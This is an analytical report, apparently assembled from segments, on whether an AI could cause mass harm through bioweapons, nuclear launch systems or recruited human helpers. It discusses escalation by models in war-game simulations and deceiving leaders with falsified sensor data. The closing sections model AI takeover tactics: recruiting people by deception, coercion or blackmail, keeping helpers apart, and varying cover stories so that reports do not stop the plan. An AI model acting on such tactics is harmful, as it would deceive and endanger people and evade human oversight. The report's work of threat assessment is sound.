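Some of these results count against the tacit-knowledge argument. Experts had expected cell growing to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the internet-only group taught themselves within weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, have since examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the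 only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could correct bad advice much sooner than they could give a beginner hands-on skill.

However, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial also did not cover large-scale production or spreading an organism.

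Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and leading experts averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. High scores on such tests do not translate directly into success in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026, or one with trained biologists.

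### Developers' judgements in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model would cross the CB-2 threshold if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

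A well-resourced team already has trained staff and a laboratory, so an AI could save it months without teaching anyone to handle cells. Hong and colleagues' result for novices provides almost no evidence about such a team. The CB-1 judgement is harder to reconcile with the trial, but it concerns newer models and people with somewhat more background.

Anthropic's judgements also depend partly on computer-based tests. The most recent automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR's reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which involves no laboratory work (*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*). Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to launch the related model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

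Developers have been more reassuring about particular conversations. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot had volunteered parts of an attack plan that he had not thought to ask about. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts also told the Times that an attack would still take significant expertise. The participants in Hong and colleagues' study also had access to plenty of information, and most could not use it.

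### An AI acting alone

In all these assessments, a person with a laboratory decides to make the weapon and does the physical work, using knowledge provided by the AI. An AI acting alone would already have the knowledge but would need a way to get the physical work done. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

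Trials with novices are a poor guide to how an autonomous AI would perform. Zhang and colleagues found that on computer-based tasks, models working alone often beat novices using the same models. For laboratory work, an AI could try to hire trained technicians instead of beginners. The technicians would catch many of the mistakes that misled Hong and colleagues' participants.

Trained technicians would also be more likely to recognise a dangerous project, because the skills needed to do the work also help them understand it. The AI could try to keep each helper from seeing the whole project, but this would limit communication between them, a difficulty Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in secret programmes. An AI that received every helper's reports could make up for some of the lost communication, but it could not learn what a technician had failed to notice or could not put into words.

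A hostile AI would also remove a protection largely separate from laboratory skill, which is that few people have both the motive and the knowledge to cause a pandemic. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology. An AI that wanted to cause a pandemic could also have that expertise.

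### Automated laboratories

A cloud laboratory lets customers run experiments remotely, with robots doing much of the work. Vogel notes in *AI and bio threat assessments* that experts have identified such laboratories as a possible future way to produce biological weapons on demand.

OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a standard protein. The method used machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of tiny reactions, and the robots measured out the liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature and recorded how much protein each produced. Software then returned the results to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698, according to Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize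 the cost and titer*. Their paper reports 29,527 different mixtures tested in six months, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000.

Ginkgo's staff still prepared the ingredients, loaded them into the machines and unloaded them afterwards. When results varied too much, staff tested solutions by hand and changed them so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They also improved the preparation of the cell extract and repeated some of the best reactions by hand in tubes. GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, but people had to buy them, and most of the suggested enzymes were not on sale. OpenAI acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and experienced operators.

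The project shows that an AI can plan thousands of experiments and learn from the results with little human help in between. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because the robots repeated one well-understood procedure, while growing and handling a dangerous organism would involve different work and more ways to fail. OpenAI says the results may have implications for biosecurity.

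The protection that laboratories provide depends largely on who examines an order. In this project, both companies knew what the experiments were for. Software checked each design before the robots ran it, but OpenAI says the purpose was to ensure that the robots could physically carry it out, so the check would not catch a dangerous experiment that was feasible. A laboratory could ask unknown customers who they are and why they want an experiment, much as DNA suppliers can screen orders. The laboratory's technicians might not notice a problem on their own, because Ginkgo's system runs many workflows at once, and someone loading trays of liquid need not know what any of them is for.

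### Applying the five tests

No machine can yet do everything needed to make a biological weapon, so people are still hard to replace. Automation has gone furthest in routine steps. People still supply materials and deal with unexpected problems, and tacit knowledge matters most in dealing with those problems.

Vector's scientists knew they were working on weapons, but a technician at a commercial laboratory who is helping to make one may see only one ordinary task. An employee of such a laboratory can usually refuse a suspicious job with little personal risk. A scientist in a state programme or a cult has much less freedom to refuse, though the possible sabotage at Aum suggests that someone there may have resisted covertly.

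A single refusal could seriously damage a plan that relied on a small expert team, as the Soviet factory's dependence on visiting scientists suggests. It would do much less harm to a plan that used commercial services, because an AI could take a rejected order to another company unless the first one warned its competitors or the authorities.

Laboratory skill may stop being a barrier before the danger has passed. Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, and wrong answers from the models caused some of the failures. Automated laboratories could also reduce the amount of skilled handwork. Neither better models nor automation would remove the need to experiment, and each failed attempt uses time and materials and gives people in the laboratory another chance to notice something wrong.

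## Human control over the launch of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI trying to use them would not need anyone to do difficult laboratory work. It would need a leader to order a launch and crews to carry it out, or a way to launch without them. Governments have spent decades designing procedures to stop thieves, rogue officers and faulty equipment from starting a nuclear war. These procedures are much less effective when everyone follows them correctly but believes something false.

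### From a warning to a launch

The American procedure is the best known. If Russia fired long-range missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines within about a minute, and radars would detect the missiles several minutes later. If officers at warning centres judged the attack to be real, commanders would brief the president in an emergency conference. The president would choose from a set of prepared plans and prove his identity with a code from a card he carries. A military command centre would then send a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. The crews would check part of the order against codes from a locked safe and launch if the two matched.

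A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. After detection, assessment and briefing, the president might have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. American land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes of the order, and nobody can call them back.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
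|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find and track missiles | Watch for faults in the equipment |
| Assessment | Estimate the number of missiles and where they will land | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Display information and options | Decide whether to launch, and at what (the president alone) |
| Order | Carry the message | Check the president's identity, then write and send the order |
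| Launch | Guide the missile | Check the order and turn the switches |

Governments choose to keep officers in the nuclear launch chain and could remove them with existing technology, whereas biologists need technicians because no machine can do the whole job.

Very few people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has this authority. An AI would therefore have to mislead one person and a small group of advisers, though they would probably have the best information their country can provide.

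### Never without authority, always with it

A government wants its nuclear weapons to fire whenever it authorizes their use and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one goal tend to harm the other. A lock that stops a thief from using a weapon may also stop a loyal crew whose commanders died before sending the code.

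The two-person rule deals with part of this problem. It requires two people to act together, and each must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

A squadron has five of these bunkers, which together control 50 missiles, and any two of the five crews can launch them. If q is the chance that any one officer refuses, both members of a crew turn their switches with probability

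c = (1 − q)²,

and at least two crews do so with probability

1 − (1 − c)⁵ − 5c(1 − c)⁴.

If nobody has given an order and only one officer in 100 would be willing to launch anyway, the chance of a launch is about one in ten million. If an order arrives that looks genuine and each officer has a one in five chance of refusing it, the squadron still launches 94 per cent of the time. Even if half the officers would refuse, it launches 37 per cent of the time. The arrangement is therefore very good at stopping a few rogue officers but very poor at stopping an order that most officers accept.

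These figures assume that the officers decide independently, which is unrealistic because they have had the same training and would receive the same message. If one is fooled, the rest probably will be too. The Air Force also avoids choosing people who might refuse to launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

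Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when many of those weapons sat on allied bases with few Americans to guard them. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock had a six-digit code and allowed ten tries, a thief who guessed would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening it. But the correct code opens the lock regardless of why someone sent it.

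Some nuclear forces don't accept the delay and risk of failure that such locks bring. Britain's submarine missiles don't have them, so a crew could physically launch without a code from London, and the government relies on the crew's discipline. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the enabling code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

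### Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one incoming American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because he believed the military had rushed it into service. Ground radars did not confirm the attack. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

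Petrov considered whether the attack made sense, which nobody had programmed the computer to do. He was far from certain, and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He also had no authority to launch anything. He removed one reason for starting a war, but it is impossible to know whether he prevented one, because his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had told them that the attack was real.

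His doubts were also statistically sound. Suppose that a system gives a serious false alarm once every ten years, and that the chance of a real surprise attack in any year is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 years, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack. An officer who saw an alarm and knew nothing else should therefore think it almost certainly false. In a severe crisis, an attack would be much more likely, so the officer should take the same alarm much more seriously.

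AI could reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. If such software removed nine in ten false alarms and missed no real attacks, about one alarm in 100 would be real in the example above. But an officer who trusted the system might find it harder to doubt the 99 false ones.

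### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system.

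Former Soviet officials have said that leaders had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and that officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. If the officers decided to launch, rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles. The designers considered a version that needed no people, but the military rejected it.

Perimeter still required a human decision to launch, but it left that decision to officers who were badly placed to make it. They would have lost contact with the outside world, and the system's sensors would have indicated that their country was under nuclear attack. They could hardly have checked this themselves, and their whole job was to retaliate.

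On the other hand, Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could have switched it on and waited, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to fire at once. Relying less on people to carry out a launch could therefore have given the leader more time to decide.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Guests on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* said that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. If a government became convinced that it needed one, it would itself remove the need for people to launch its weapons, and a false signal might then be enough to start a war.

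### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz think a government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervenes. The threat is hard to believe, because NATO could destroy Russia in return and most governments think nobody should use nuclear weapons. These reasons for doubt become much weaker if a computer would carry out the threat regardless of how Russia's leaders felt at the time.

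In one study, members of the British parliament and the British public read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

Answers to a written scenario are a limited guide to what a government would do in a real war. Russia would also have to convince its enemies that the automatic system existed and that nobody in Moscow could turn it off, and a leader who was bluffing would make the same claims. But the experiment does identify a reason besides efficiency for a government to remove people from the launch process, which is that its threats are less credible if someone might refuse to carry them out.

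AI Frontiers considers this kind of handover unlikely, especially in dictatorships, because authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to give up important decisions. This is a good reason to expect leaders to keep the power to launch for themselves. It is less reassuring about a system like Perimeter, because a leader can switch it on personally and it matters only after the leader has died.

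### When a person decides on bad information

A leader who makes the final decision can still have little real control over it if the information they rely on is false. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American warning centre, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. This check protected them because the mistake had not affected those separate sources.

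AI could weaken that protection if one program combined all the sources into a single assessment. An officer who saw only a 98 per cent likelihood of attack could not tell whether the radars and satellites agreed, or whether the program had given too much weight to one of them. RAND's extinction study noted that an AI could deceive leaders with falsified sensor data. The AI would have to falsify several kinds of data at once to fool officers who checked each source, but might need to corrupt only one program if they relied on its assessment.

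In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech published by the Arms Control Association, the group's director, Daryl Kimball, warned that an enemy could corrupt the data that an AI depends on, or attack the warning and command networks in a crisis. The Pentagon also plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems. An attack on a conventional network could then look like an attempt to disable nuclear weapons, and an error in software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear launch.

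People may also defer to a machine even when they could overrule it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had only seconds to decide. Agahi gives an example from the 2026 war with Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The use of AI in the campaign does not by itself prove that AI caused this mistake, since people have bombed the wrong buildings on bad intelligence in many earlier wars.

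The options presented to a leader can matter as much as the assessment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure might receive a menu of responses drawn up by an algorithm. If the menu listed five kinds of strike and no option to wait, a president could choose freely among them and still end up in a nuclear war.

Lack of time makes all of this worse. Kimball argues that AI's speed could undermine human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* replies that a president already has only a few minutes, and that a good AI tool could help him compare the likely military effects and civilian deaths of different options far more carefully than he could alone. The post accepts that hours with experienced advisers might be better still, but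 a president facing incoming missiles would not have that long.

Both could be right, depending on how people use the time that AI saves. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of four, the president could have three more minutes to think. Commanders could instead launch sooner, and a rival who expected this would feel pressure to do the same. Requiring a human decision allows either outcome, because it doesn't set a minimum time for making that decision.

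It is also unclear how far AI has entered the chain of decisions leading to a launch. AI Frontiers says militaries are not putting their AI spending into nuclear decisions. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who runs America's nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The two claims are compatible if AI is used only before the decision, but it could still mislead a president at that stage without having the authority to launch.

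### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced its intention, and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen, as can happen in a real crisis.

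In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for a battlefield rather than for destroying cities. The figure has spread widely, sometimes in a vaguer form. Pravda.Ru reports that the models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95 per cent of simulated crises. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline.

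The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of the 21 games, so if one more of them had passed without nuclear use, it would have been 90 per cent. The figure also depends heavily on the set-up. Payne designed the scenarios as severe crises and gave the models many nuclear options. The models had no population to lose, no allies or generals to argue with them and perhaps no reason to treat the game as real. No people played the same games, so it is hard to say whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. The models' developers have since released newer ones.

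The study therefore provides little evidence about the chance that AI would start a real nuclear war, and no government has proposed letting one of these models command its arsenal. The results are more relevant to the use of AI as an adviser. A leader who asked such a model for help would receive advice from a system that, at least in Payne's games, never recommended conceding. The effect of deadlines is especially worrying because a leader responding to a real nuclear warning would also face one.

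### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording is unusually broad because "informing" can extend the pledge to warning and assessment as well as the launch.

China joined a narrower statement in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, sees the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus against letting AI replace human judgement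 in authorising or executing a launch. But the statement does not define human control, and a president who approved a launch within a minute of receiving a false warning would arguably satisfy it.

Russia said in a report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

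The US defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy also covers the systems that confirm whether an order is genuine, but it does not forbid using AI to assess a warning of attack. A 2023 bill would have cut off federal funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

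Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for more through Resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly passed in December 2025. The nonbinding resolution asks governments to let only people control nuclear command systems and to bar AI from starting a strike by itself. According to Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state supported it, and these states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. The vote suggests that the nuclear powers want to decide for themselves what their promises require.

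In November 2026 it briefly seemed that the three largest nuclear powers might go further. The South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing an agreement on controlling the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, to be ready for their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed the story on 11 November. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* quotes one of the Post's sources as saying the talks focused on areas where agreement was possible, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control.

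The leaders met on 19 November but did not announce such an agreement. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

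Donald Trump and Xi apparently reached a separate understanding about military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, so it is broader in scope than the Biden–Xi statement. But requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control, and Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

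The two countries had already agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. It compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid misunderstandings during the Cold War. A quick call about a malfunctioning AI could prevent a war even if neither government could inspect the other's systems.

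### Making human control testable

Governments can mean very different things when they promise human control over nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need security agreements that turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

Physical safeguards are the easiest to specify. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to separate launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI, since satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect software. Intelligence would reach command centres only through data diodes, which let information travel in one direction. Human operators would have to handle the intelligence, and a launch would require two mechanical keys. An inspector could examine a diode or a key switch without seeing secret code. However, a diode would not stop false information travelling in the permitted direction.

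A government would have to test people to find out whether they would catch false information. It could insert false attacks into exercises without telling the officers, then record how many questioned the AI's assessment and how long they took. It could require satellite and radar warnings to reach the president separately, without the same program interpreting both. It could also set a minimum time for the decision whenever enough of its weapons would survive an attack, since a country that can retaliate later does not have to decide within minutes.

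Rival governments would find it much harder to check these measures in each other's bunkers. They would be reluctant to show how their warning systems work or how often their officers make mistakes, because an enemy could use either fact to plan an attack. Even a successful inspection would confirm the measures only for that day, because officers could reconnect a network or change a program soon after the inspectors left. They would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when a faster launch seemed most useful.

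## How an AI could get people to do the work

Missile crews work under government rules meant to prevent misuse, including the two-person rule. Most of the people an AI would need, such as drivers, technicians and landlords, have no such rules. Many already take instructions from strangers by email, so an AI without a body could try to recruit them.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would not need bodies or superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity. He considered what would happen if many systems with roughly human abilities tried this together, leaving aside why they might want to.

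There could be hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI. Karnofsky assumed that training the first one would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each, equal to around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money by trading or inventing things, and spend it on more computers and on human help.

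Karnofsky suggested that AI systems could recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AI systems were in charge. These recruits would rent servers and buy property where the AI systems could run safely, do research and eventually build weapons. Since a person would officially own everything, the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. Karnofsky compared the AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought we should worry about such a population, and so about AI.

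The argument is most convincing about the first steps. Renting a server or signing a lease is ordinary business that one person can do, and neither the landlord nor the tenant has to know that an AI is involved. The argument is less convincing about factories and military equipment. Hundreds of millions of AI copies could write to everyone on Earth, but they could not do the physical work themselves. That work would take far more people than the first steps, and Timothy B. Lee's objection that some of them would talk still applies.

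Karnofsky also assumed that the AI systems would coordinate with each other, including the ones people were relying on for help. If some reported the others, recruiting people would be much riskier. He called his detailed scenarios speculative and offered them only as examples of how a takeover might work.

### Payment, deception, coercion and alliance

Payment is the simplest way to get help. Employees and contractors often know little about what their work is ultimately for, and an AI with access to money could pay them just as anyone else could. But payments leave records, and few people would knowingly help with mass murder for money.

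An AI could deceive people about the purpose of the work or about who is asking for it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, the helper who mixes the proteins is deceived about both. Such a lie is easy to maintain for one short task but harder for a long project, because the helper sees more and asks more questions. Secrecy would also hinder skilled work, as it did in biological weapons programmes.

An AI could coerce people through blackmail or threats. Karnofsky thought AI systems might threaten a few key people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies. Someone under threat already knows something is wrong, and has a strong reason to go to the police if they expect protection. They also have a reason to do the work badly. Coercion is therefore more plausible for a single act that the AI can check than for months of careful laboratory work.

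An ally knows what the AI is doing and helps anyway, perhaps to gain power, out of ideology, or because the AI seems likely to win. Such people are rare, but Aum Shinrikyo found skilled members who were willing to work on weapons of mass murder. An ally can keep secrets, solve problems without instructions and recruit others. The AI would have difficulty making its promises believable, because once in control it would no longer need the ally. Paying in advance could partly solve this problem.

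### How many refusals a plan can survive

Suppose a plan needs n particular people, and each independently refuses with probability q. The chance that they all cooperate is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a plan needs ten people to cooperate and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If hiding the plan's purpose cuts each person's chance of refusing to 2 per cent, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A plan that needed only one person, who knew its purpose and had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, would succeed about as often, at 80 per cent.

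The calculation changes if the AI can replace anyone who refuses. If a share a of suitable people would agree, the chance of finding at least one after m approaches is

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

If one person in 1,000 would agree to help, someone who approaches 5,000 people has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. A human conspirator would find it exhausting to approach 5,000 people, but an AI could write to them all in an afternoon.

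| What the plan needs | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|
| Ten particular people, each with a 20% chance of refusing | 11% |
| The same ten people, each with a 2% chance of refusing | 82% |
| Any one of 5,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of agreeing | 99% |
| Any one of 200 specialists, each with a 0.1% chance of agreeing | 18% |
| Ten helpers, each from a separate group of 5,000 with a 0.1% chance of agreeing | 93% |

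The number of helpers a plan needs can be a poor guide to how hard the plan is to carry out. Ten roles that thousands of people could fill are a much smaller obstacle than one role that only 200 people in the world could fill.

### Suspicion, reporting and detection

These figures assume that people decide independently, which is as unrealistic here as it is for missile crews. Suppose instead that ten people all become suspicious and refuse together one time in five, and otherwise all cooperate. Each person still has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, but the plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent.

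When an AI needs only one helper, it is worse off if people tend to react the same way. If everyone would see through an offer, sending it to 5,000 people is no better than sending it to one. To get around this, the AI could try different stories on different people.

Suspicion can also spread. If one worried worker talks to colleagues, everyone's chance of refusing might rise from 2 to 20 per cent, and a plan that needed all ten of them would then have an 11 per cent chance of success. An AI would therefore have good reason to choose helpers who never meet.

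Reporting matters even more than refusal, because a person who refuses and says nothing costs the AI only one message. Let r be the share of people approached who make an effective report, meaning one that leads somebody to stop the plan. If the AI can keep approaching people for as long as it likes, the chance that it finds a helper before an effective report is

a ÷ (a + r).

If an AI needs ten helpers and has plenty of candidates for each role, its chance of recruiting all ten is this fraction to the tenth power. The table assumes that one person in 1,000 would agree to help.

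| Share who report effectively | Chance of finding one helper first | Chance of finding ten helpers first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | Almost zero |

Even rare reports can defeat a plan that needs many recruits. But most suspicions never lead to an effective report. People get fraudulent messages all the time and usually delete them, and a police officer who hears about one strange job offer has little reason to think it is part of a larger plan. A company or agency that collected and compared these reports could make each one far more useful.

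After the AI finds helpers, somebody may still discover the plan. If the risk of discovery is 1 per cent a week, a one-week job has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden, but a 100-week job has only a 37 per cent chance.

### Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people helped make an atomic bomb without knowing it. The US Army built a secret town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium, and by 1945 around 80,000 people worked there. Most learned what the work was for only when the United States bombed Hiroshima that August.

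At one of the plants, Y-12, machines called calutrons used magnets to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the more common kind. Young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and adjusted knobs to keep the needles on their dials within set limits. Their supervisors taught them which readings to aim for, but not what the machines produced. Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer who helped run the project, later recalled a contest in which these operators produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small changes in the readings.

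The project depended on the operators, but they could not object to the bomb because they did not know they were helping to build one. Many might have helped anyway, since their country was at war. Their ignorance mattered mainly because it kept the secret from spreading.

Keeping that secret took the power of a state. The Army forced families off the land, fenced the site, guarded the gates and recruited residents to inform on their neighbours. It could dismiss anyone who talked too much. Government censors asked newspapers not to write about the work. Because the government ran the project, a worker who guessed the truth had no separate authority to alert.

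An AI with no government behind it would have a much harder time keeping such a project secret. If each of 80,000 workers independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the project to someone willing to stop it, the chance of keeping it secret would be about one in 3,000 (0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰). Even the Army did not keep everything secret. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge and passed information to Moscow.

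The Army needed many informed scientists and managers to divide the work into tasks that uninformed people could do. An AI that understood the whole project could do much of this planning itself, but it would still need someone on site who understood the machines when they broke down in unexpected ways. If it had already gained control of a government, it could use that government's guards and censors too.

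### Testing AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers were from the University of Oxford, other institutions and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

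In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

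The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
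|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

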